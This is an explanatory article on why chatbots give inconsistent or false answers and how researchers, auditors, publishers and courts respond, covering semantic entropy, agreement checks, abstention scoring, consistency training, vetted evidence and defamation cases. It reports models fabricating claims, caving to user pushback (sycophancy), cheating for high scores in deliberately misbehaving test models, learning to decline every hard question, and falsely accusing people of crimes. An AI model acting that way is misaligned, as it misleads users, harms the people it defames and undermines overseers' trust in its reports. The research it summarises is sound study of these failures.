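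The entailment has to hold both ways because a vague answer can follow from a precise one without meaning the same thing. "Born in Queens" entails "born in New York City", but the reverse isn't true. Requiring entailment both ways can also cause false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" on one run and "1 October 1998" on others, the software put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

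Once the answers are in groups, the software calculates their entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and ln is the natural logarithm. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

For ten answers, entropy ranges from ln 1, or 0, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, when they all have different meanings. The formula doesn't measure whether the answers are true, so ten identical wrong answers also give 0.

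This version uses only counts, so it works even when only the chatbot's text is available. The main version uses the model's probabilities instead, and the two performed about equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one in 79% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. Without grouping answers by meaning, the figure was 69%. They used early models, such as Llama 2, and made the questions harder by withholding the passages that contained the answers.

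The researchers also adapted the method to check biographies written by GPT-4. Software split each biography into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and compared the claim with three new answers to each question. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But the researchers said semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

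### Newer models and cheaper versions

Later tests found other weaknesses. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. When a model made up several claims in a row, semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on the later ones than on the first, so the warning was weaker. There were also nearly four times as many later made-up claims as first ones. Chakrabarti attributes the lower entropy to the model building on its own made-up claim, after which its uncertainty drops almost immediately. The largest of the four models had only 8 billion parameters, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a commercial chatbot.

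Some fabrications also vary little between answers, even when they first appear. *HACK* (2025) found fabrications with low semantic entropy in models from Mistral, and more of them at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. A company that lowers the temperature to make answers more consistent therefore also makes this kind of check less effective.

A model that gives a wrong answer often had a fair chance of giving the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point where each settled on an answer. The correct concept had a probability of at least 20% in 16 to 47% of the fabricated answers, depending on the model. If new runs have the same odds, an answer with a 20% probability would appear at least once in ten runs about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% of the time in a single run.

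Running a model ten extra times takes a lot of computation, and so does comparing the results. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids this by training a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar probes from 2025 that work on long answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to make the estimate itself with much less computation.

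Companies could run such probes on every answer, but outsiders can't use them on a chatbot whose internal numbers are secret. Like semantic entropy itself, a probe that estimates it misses mistakes the chatbot makes consistently. If ten sampled answers would all repeat a mistake, a perfect probe would estimate an entropy of zero.

### What 265,000 samples showed about agreement

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest study of this blind spot. For a graduate computing course, 53 people asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each question 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. Some were four-option questions from a graduate-level science test, and the rest came from a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

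Ding used Spearman's rho to measure how well agreement between answers predicted whether the most common answer was right. A rho of 0 means no relation, and 1 means more agreement always goes with more correct answers. Across 12 combinations of model, instructions and test, rho ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher in mathematics (0.31 to 0.59) than in science (0.20 to 0.38), perhaps because wrong answers coincide more easily when there are only four options.

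The full GPT-4.1, which Ding calls the frontier model, was the most consistent on the science questions but not the most accurate. An entry is one person's set of 50 answers to one question. In 77% of the full model's entries, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement entries. On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often, but they were more likely to be correct when it did. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures and each model's overall accuracy.

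| Model | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong when agreement was high | Wrong when agreement was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

High agreement roughly halved the error rate for mini but made much less difference for GPT-4.1. Flagging only GPT-4.1's lower-agreement entries would have missed about 70% of its wrong answers.

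GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and doesn't reason at length before answering, so the 48% shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. But a small check on newer models had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 science questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, but only 20% of its answers that reached 80% agreement were wrong. Ding also warns that some of the questions may have the wrong answer listed as correct.

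Part of the agreement between repeated answers came from the position of the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose the same answer, regardless of its letter, on only 35% of them. Both models tested avoided option D, whatever it contained. Asking the same question 50 times can't reveal this kind of bias, because the options stay in the same order.

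Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed the data to find out why wrong answers agree. They calculated how much agreement to expect if a model had a fixed preference for certain wrong answers on each question and every run were independent. These preferences accounted for 81 to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers in science, 59 to 78% in mathematics, and nearly all of it in five newer open models. They call agreement "graded evidence, not certification". They also cite Tan and colleagues, who found that consistent errors don't become less frequent as models get larger.

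Agreement was more useful for saving money. Ding calculated that a system could use 60% fewer runs, with the same error rate, by stopping once the answers agreed.

### Asking different models

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't remove its tendency to give a particular wrong answer, but another company's model may not share that tendency. Leading chatbots often give different verdicts on the same claim. When they agree, their agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is correct if their errors are independent.

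Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time, and they choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option half the time. They are then both right 70% of the time and choose the same wrong option 5% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 93% of the time. This is still much better than 80%, but the risk of error is more than three times as high as with independent errors.

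Real models' errors are far from independent. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues gave mathematics problems to several open models in *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026). When more than one model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some pairs of models still made correlated choices when they were shown a random string of characters and told to choose A, B, C or D, so shared facts in the training data can't be the whole explanation.

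The researchers also pooled 125 answers per question, 25 from each of five open models, on four sets of yes-or-no questions. None of five ways of combining the answers was consistently more accurate than asking once, so a large majority is weaker evidence than it looks. This doesn't prove that a second opinion is useless, because a vote that includes weak models can easily do worse than the best model alone.

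Ding also found that models from different companies share errors. On the 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as expected by chance.

Other researchers have had better results. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave each problem once to independently trained models and used their agreement to choose the answer. This could outperform models trained specifically to judge reasoning. In *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs*, Yao, Mathew and colleagues (2024) estimated how reliable each model was instead of giving every model an equal vote. On three sets of factual questions, their method was better than existing ones at identifying true answers and abstaining from false ones.

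Checking an answer with a second model is probably better than running the same model again, because the second model may not share the first one's tendencies. The advantage is smaller when two products are built on the same underlying model or two chatbots cite the same web page.

### Showing users where the answers differ

Most of these methods produce a score that users never see. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that shows users the disagreement between answers. It displays one answer, splits it into single claims, turns each claim into a question, and looks for the answer to that question in other responses to the same prompt.

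Small bars above key words show the result. Blue stands for texts that support the claim, orange for texts that contradict it, and empty space for texts that don't mention it. A user who clicks on a birth year sees the other years the model gave and the sentences they came from.

The RELIC interface makes it practical to compare answers, which people find hard to do themselves. In a preliminary study with an ordinary interface, one of five participants found it too difficult to compare more than three answers. In the main study, all ten participants said they would never deliberately ask ChatGPT the same thing several times and compare the results, but they did look through the alternative answers in RELIC.

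Their task was to check a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic flamingo. Some made uncertain claims less specific. For example, two changed his birthplace from "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts" because all the alternatives were in that state. When most of the texts left out a claim but none contradicted it, some deleted the claim, while others kept it if it was a minor detail.

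Participants rated RELIC 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use but only 4.6 for how confident they felt using it. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people caught more errors than they would have without the tool. One participant accepted a birth year because more than half of the texts gave it, but most of the texts can contain the same mistake. Three participants asked for evidence from outside the model.

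### What a user gains by asking twice

Without such a tool, a user can still ask a chatbot the same question again. A new conversation is better for this, because in the old one the first answer becomes part of the input. If the chatbot saves details from earlier chats, a temporary chat that doesn't use them is better still. Answers that give a name, date or amount are the easiest to compare.

The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which models had to give the same answer twice, shows roughly how much this helps. Grok 4 was right about 51% of the time when it answered once and about 71% when its two answers agreed, so roughly three in ten of its matching answers were still wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 improved less, from about 55% to 63%. SimpleQA's questions are obscure, so the percentages would be different for everyday questions.

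Asking twice also misses many conflicts that asking ten times would reveal. With the 7, 2 and 1 split from the entropy example, a user who asks twice gets two different answers only 46% of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.2² − 0.1²). Rewording the question or reordering the options for the second attempt can also reveal answers that depend on the wording or order.

If the answers conflict, looking up the fact is usually better than asking a third time. When Manakul and colleagues replaced their 20 extra GPT-3 texts with the opening paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article, average precision on the harder test rose from 53% to 65%.

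## Making answers more accurate through training, vetted evidence and stated uncertainty

Comparing repeated answers can expose a guess, but it doesn't stop the model from guessing. Developers can train a model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, or to give the same answer however a user words the question. They can also give it evidence that people have checked, or have it show users when an answer is uncertain.

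### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most tests encourage guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than no answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that would change this. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

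p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the model has a 60% chance of being right. Answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, on average, so the model should decline. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The rule can reverse the ranking of two models. The last two columns of the table apply it to the SimpleQA results of OpenAI's o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) and GPT-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong).

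| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score with a 60% chance of being right | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −651 | −212 |

A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both models at any threshold of 0.5 or higher, but it would be useless, which is the usual complaint about cautious systems. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told the two models about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the instructions, as some school exams do, so that a model can adjust how often it answers.

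Telling a model that errors will be penalized may not be enough to make it decline when it is unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test that gave leading models of the time school mathematics problems, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for an error. At 100 points, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 99%. The models still rarely declined, and they gave many wrong answers.

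Researchers have therefore tried building the penalty for wrong answers into training. The model attempts each training question several times, and software scores each attempt +1 if it is right, 0 if the model declines to answer, and below zero if it is wrong. Training then makes the attempts that scored above average for that question more likely.

*KARL* (2026) reports that this kind of training improved accuracy but eliminated abstention when it used the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Rewarding abstention can cause the opposite failure, which *KARL* calls an "abstention trap". Early in training, a model gets most hard questions wrong, so declining usually scores above average, and the model can learn to decline before it has found any right answers. Once it declines on every attempt at a question, all attempts score the same and it stops learning from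 that question.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) offers one way to keep models that search the web from declining too many questions. The researchers first estimate the model's chance of getting each training question right, and use these estimates to work out how many questions in a batch it should decline. If it declines more than that, they reduce the reward for declining.

Even when the training works, somebody has to choose the penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer fabrications. Someone settling an argument about football may want the chatbot's best guess, but someone checking a drug dose probably doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty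 produces only one such balance, and describes how to train a single model to follow whatever confidence threshold the prompt states.

Companies seem to have chosen very different balances between guessing and declining to answer. On the AA-Omniscience test, GPT-5.5 was far more likely than Claude Opus 4.7 to guess when it didn't know the answer. But refusing more often doesn't always mean a chatbot is more honest about uncertainty, because some chatbots also decline to discuss politically sensitive subjects.

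### Training for the same answer

Developers can also reward a model for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a study by researchers at the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland, did this with small models that looked up Wikipedia passages before answering. Another model wrote six paraphrases of each training question, and the model in training answered each paraphrase four times. The researchers rewarded each of the 24 answers for its average similarity to answers to the other paraphrases. To save computation, they compared each answer with only three of the 20 answers to the other five paraphrases, and measured similarity by counting shared words.

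For short factual questions, the researchers rewarded both agreement and matching the correct answer. For questions that need a longer explanation, they rewarded only agreement. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Question set | What earned a reward | Consistency across paraphrases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Agreement and right answers | 77.8% → 91.3% | 56% → 77% |
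| ELI5 (explanations) | Agreement only | 62.8% → 72.7% | 74% → 78% |
| Natural Questions (longer answers) | Agreement only | 53.2% → 59.3% | 61% → 59% |

Consistency rose on all three sets, but accuracy rose substantially only where the researchers also rewarded right answers. In a separate test on TriviaQA with a smaller Qwen model, rewarding agreement alone gave 79.0% consistency and 51.5% accuracy. Rewarding right answers alone gave 75.0% and 54.0%, and rewarding both gave 81.8% and 60.0%.

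Rewarding a model for giving consistent answers can reinforce errors, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, however the question is worded, and the right answer 40% of the time. The wrong answer will match about 60% of the answers to other paraphrases, compared with about 40% for the right answer, so it earns a higher reward. Training could therefore make the model give the wrong answer every time, and users would no longer see the conflicting answers that might have warned them of the mistake.

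Africa and Mani (2026) found evidence of this risk in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. At the UK AI Security Institute, they applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave in various ways. The training usually reduced some faults, such as cheating to get a high score. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12 to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to suppress intermittent faults and strengthen stable ones. The faults they studied were artificial, but many of chatbots' factual errors are also stable, so consistency training may strengthen those too.

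### Resisting pushback without ignoring evidence

Researchers at Google DeepMind had better results reducing sycophancy in models that had not been trained to misbehave. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first recorded a model's answer to a plain question. They then added a remark from the user favoring a wrong answer, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. After training, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted such remarks 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, improved from 70.4% to 80.0%, and its accuracy rose slightly.

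This method uses the model's own answer as the target, so it helps only where that answer was right. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of the training on two small models. In 239 of the 1,213 training questions, the user's hint named the correct answer. The Gemma model's own answer was wrong on 144 of those, so the version that Irpan and colleagues used for Gemini trained it to keep a wrong answer. All four versions reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones.

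A hint without evidence deserves little weight even when it is right, so this is not necessarily a serious loss. The position of the hint may matter more, because an objection in a real conversation comes after the question and the answer. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question, and two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the effect of wrong hints placed at the end of the prompt.

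It is much worse if a model also learns to ignore evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. On a set of fact-checking questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 originally abandoned about 91% of its right answers under pressure and used the notes to correct about 80% of its wrong ones.

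Ma and colleagues then trained the model to keep right answers under pressure. Afterward, it abandoned them 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also used the notes to correct itself 53.7 points less often. A company that tested only for sycophancy would have counted the training as a success.

The trade-off was not universal, since the same training made Llama 3.1 better at both tasks on questions about obscure people and works. Training it on both kinds of conversation together also solved most of the problem on the fact-checking questions, where it gave way 26.4 points less often and corrected itself about as well as before. But for each of the four models in the study, this combined training failed to improve both tasks on at least one of the four question sets.

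Short replies may explain part of the conflict between resisting pushback and correcting mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the two became separate behaviours when small models had enough space to finish their reasoning. Telling a small Qwen model not to change its answer without a reason was less useful. It reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned only from 7.9% to 7.3%, a difference too small to mean much.

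### Giving the model vetted evidence

Better evidence can improve a model's answers without retraining. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say they didn't have enough information.

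The researchers built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles. GPT-3.5 had written the summaries, and when two people checked 100 of them, they found at most three minor inaccuracies. For each claim, software found the three, six or nine most similar summaries and gave them to the model.

DeVerna and colleagues scored each model with macro F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the model was right when it used the label with the share of claims deserving the label that it found. Macro F1 averages these scores over the six labels, and a perfect score is 1. Without search or summaries, ordinary models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that GPT-4o rose from 0.27 to 0.90 with the summaries. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average.

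Open web search had mixed results. The Gemini models did worse with search than without it, and almost never cited a web page. GPT-4o's search version scored 0.50 higher than its ordinary version, and adding the summaries raised the score by another 0.16. Search alone thus accounted for about three-quarters of that model's total gain, which is better than the paper's description of "only moderate gains" suggests. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Google's search has probably improved, given Gemini's first place in the 2026 Stanford news test.

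The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the top three results included the summary for the claim being checked 96% of the time. A model could therefore get most of the answers right by finding that summary and copying its verdict. This is useful in a chatbot, since false claims often come back after fact-checkers have dealt with them. But the score doesn't show that a model can judge a new claim from good evidence, and DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news.

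Full Fact's trial showed that chatbots most need help with new claims. But a vetted database can't help with a claim until someone has investigated it, which is slow and expensive.

Whoever runs the database also decides what counts as evidence. In this study, PolitiFact's journalists chose which claims to check, wrote the articles and set the verdicts that the researchers treated as correct. A different organisation might have chosen other claims or rated some of the same ones differently, since professional fact-checkers often disagree. Open search doesn't remove this problem. The sources the GPT models found that way were nearly all credible but leaned left politically, even with PolitiFact excluded.

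Old verdicts can also become misleading. The PolitiFact archive goes back to 2007, and a claim about the current unemployment rate may be true one year and false the next. Someone has to date each entry, replace those that no longer apply, and decide what the chatbot should do when two conflict.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

If a chatbot can't find good evidence, it can still warn the user that it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to such warnings. They asked 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. All participants could also search the web.

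For two of the groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). Participants also rated how willing they would be to use the system, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
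| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Half with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| Half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and accuracy rose by about nine points. Impersonal wording had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system, so a company might lose customers by adding it.

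The AI's expressions of doubt reduced overreliance, but when it was wrong, people would still have done better without its answer. On questions the AI got wrong, people who had no access to it answered correctly 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who saw its answers without any doubt. In the first-person group, people answered correctly on 52.0% of the questions where the AI was wrong and expressed doubt.

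The researchers added expressions of doubt at random, so the doubt appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones. In the first-person group, these warnings raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those differences held for other systems, random warnings would lower overall accuracy once a chatbot was right more than about 74% of the time (8.4/11.4). The estimates are rough, but a chatbot that is usually right would need to put its warnings mostly on its wrong answers for them to help.

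### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated system can still be inaccurate. If a model gets half of a set of yes-or-no questions right and always states 50% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

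A model's internal probabilities are often fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, which penalises the model more the less probability it gave to the text that came next. Kalai and colleagues show that if the model's high-probability statements were too probable as a group, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so this training pushes the model towards calibration. Later training has other aims, such as producing answers that people prefer, and can undo this calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before this later training and much less closely afterwards.

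Users normally see a model's words instead of its probabilities. A model writes "I'm 90% sure" one token at a time, like the rest of its answer, and nothing forces the number to match its internal probabilities. Kim, Liao and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' expressions of confidence and doubt were poorly calibrated. The models in the Lenz study were also nearly always confident, even though they often disagreed.

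The scoring rule for abstention also depends on calibration. If a model estimates a 90% chance of being right when the true chance is 60%, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

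## Outside testing, publishers' demands and legal liability

Only the company that runs a chatbot can retrain it, change how it searches or make it express doubt. Outsiders can test its answers and publish the results, and publishers can bargain over how chatbots use their articles. People harmed by a false answer can sue, but the law covers some kinds of harm much better than others.

### What a fair audit needs

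An audit of consistency has to separate the effects of chance, wording, date and product, which isn't possible when each question is asked once a day, as Full Fact does. Five chatbots answering 22 questions once a day for 70 days produce 7,700 answers. The same number of answers could cover seven dates, with two wordings of each question and five runs of each wording per date. If the five runs of one wording on one date disagree, chance is enough to explain the difference. If the two wordings consistently get different answers, the wording is probably responsible.

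Auditors can catch rarer errors with more runs. If a chatbot makes an error in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the error | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

In the seven-date design, each chatbot is asked each question 70 times. This would probably catch an error that occurs on 5% of runs but would miss about half of those that occur on 1%. Even a 1% error matters for a popular question, because if a million people ask it, about 10,000 get the wrong answer.

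Auditors also have to test each product separately. Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 common questions to six AI tools in September 2025. It reported that Google's AI Overviews did better than Google's Gemini chatbot on legal and health questions, but worse on money, travel and consumer rights. A single score for "Google's AI" would have hidden these differences. The developer channel is still useful because it lets auditors keep the model and its settings constant, but they need to run the same questions on the public website to check whether the results carry over.

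Testers need to record the date of each answer and, if possible, the model version. In the EBU's 2025 study, journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it, without knowing which chatbot it came from. The broadcasters published the results more than four months after collecting the answers, and by then OpenAI had replaced the default model in the free version of ChatGPT.

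Marking the answers probably takes more work than any other part of outside testing. The EBU's study needed 271 journalists, and some said checking a single answer could take hours. Asking each question several times adds to the work, but software can first group the answers by meaning. People can then mark one answer from each group and check a sample of the rest for grouping mistakes.

Full Fact published its questions and model answers, so anyone can dispute the marking, but a company can also fix those 22 answers without improving anything else. Auditors could avoid this by publishing each round's questions afterwards, then replacing some and keeping the rest to measure change.

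### Who should run the tests

A company that tests its own chatbot can choose the questions and decide whether to publish the results. Full Fact began its benchmark because it found no independent, systematic evaluation of these tools in the public interest. The Open Data Institute's research director, Elena Simperl, also called for more independent benchmarks and public testing, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

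The head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there was broad agreement on letting independent auditors into AI companies, and that these auditors should not be embedded in the companies. They would verify that AI systems are safe, but a system could pass a safety inspection and still give outdated information, such as last year's benefit rate.

The companies complained that Full Fact's trial used the developer channel and older models. Giving outside testers access to the versions the public uses would answer those complaints. Google objected to NPR's test because people rarely ask such questions. That is harder for outsiders to check, since only the companies know what their users ask, but they could settle it by giving auditors anonymised figures.

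Broadcasters that test chatbots also have an interest in the results, because they compete with chatbots for audiences. DW's director general, Barbara Massing, responded to the EBU study by calling for regulation and for a fair share of the money that technology companies make from journalism. This doesn't make the broadcasters' marking wrong, but it is another reason to publish the answers along with the scores.

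### What publishers want

The broadcasters have also set out what they think a good answer looks like. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, name four components:

- Accuracy: the facts and quotations are correct and up to date.
- Context: the answer includes the information and viewpoints a reader needs, and conveys how certain each claim is.
- Opinion and fact: the reader can tell them apart and see whose opinion it is.
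- Sourcing: the key claims have relevant sources that support them and that the reader can open.

The BBC and the EBU's joint toolkit lists 38 ways answers fail, 14 of which involve sourcing. This detail helps because similar errors can need different fixes. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, although the page it cited had the correct information. Copilot put NATO's membership at 30 instead of 32 because it accurately repeated a 2023 article. Reading the source correctly would have fixed the first error, but fixing the second required a newer source.

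Consistency is listed separately, under operational problems, and the standard is that answers should be "reasonably consistent" when the wording varies. The example is a question about whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada named Canada and Mexico as his main targets, while Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT named the European Union. Yezza and colleagues suggest that the chatbots tailored their answers to the user's country, but call the example only suggestive. The broadcasters also used different chatbots, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

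The broadcasters' demands go beyond accuracy. In May 2025 the EBU (2025) and WAN-IFRA, a world association of news publishers, asked AI companies to follow five principles: get permission before using news content, recognise its value, show the original source, draw on a range of news media and enter a formal dialogue about standards. With FIPP, a magazine publishers' association, they later started a campaign called Facts In : Facts Out. FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI* quotes the EBU's news director, Liz Corbin, as saying that the AI industry was "not making that a priority". According to InPublishing, the organisers also presented the campaign as an invitation to collaborate.

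Some of these demands could work against each other. Clear attribution would make answers easier to check, but a permission rule could leave chatbots with fewer good sources if publishers refuse or the two sides can't agree on a price. Many broadcasters in the EBU's study normally try to block AI assistants from their websites and lifted the blocks only while collecting the answers.

The companies have released better models and signed licensing deals with some publishers, but neither step commits them to accuracy. The EBU has pressed regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. In July 2026, at an event alongside a United Nations meeting in Geneva, it was still calling for enforceable accountability. The formal requests made there were narrower. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public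 service media* (2026), the EBU asked the UN to recognise public broadcasters as a "trust anchor". The only request that mentioned accurate AI came from a children's charity and concerned systems that affect children.

### When a company's own chatbot is wrong

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

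In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on its answer. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another was wrong. It awarded Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees.

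This decision holds a business responsible for the contradictory answers it gives, which seems right when the question is about its own prices. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is harder to apply to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't sell Air Canada's tickets and warns users in its terms not to treat ChatGPT as their only source of facts. The principle may matter more for organisations that put a chatbot on their own websites. The UK government, for example, announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic in January 2026 to develop assistants for public services, as Computer Weekly reports.

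### False claims about people and businesses

Someone who sues for defamation in the United States generally has to show that a false statement of fact reached another person, that it did harm and that the defendant was at fault. If the plaintiff is a private person, fault usually means carelessness. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

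The radio host Mark Walters could not meet these requirements when he sued OpenAI. A journalist had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open the link, but when the journalist tried again, it wrote a summary that falsely accused Walters of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon established that the claim was false, and Walters had not proved fault or any loss.

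A business that has lost customers may have a stronger case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI confused it with other companies that were facing legal action. PPC Land reports that Google's autocomplete also suggested searches about a Wolf River lawsuit. Wolf River claimed $24.7 million in damages for 2024. In January 2026 a judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case to federal court (Reason, 2026) and sent it back to state court (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026). The ruling didn't decide whether Google had defamed anyone. In another case, a man sued Google in Illinois over an AI Overview that allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Google's motion to dismiss was pending in November 2025 (Mealey's, *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues*,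 2025).

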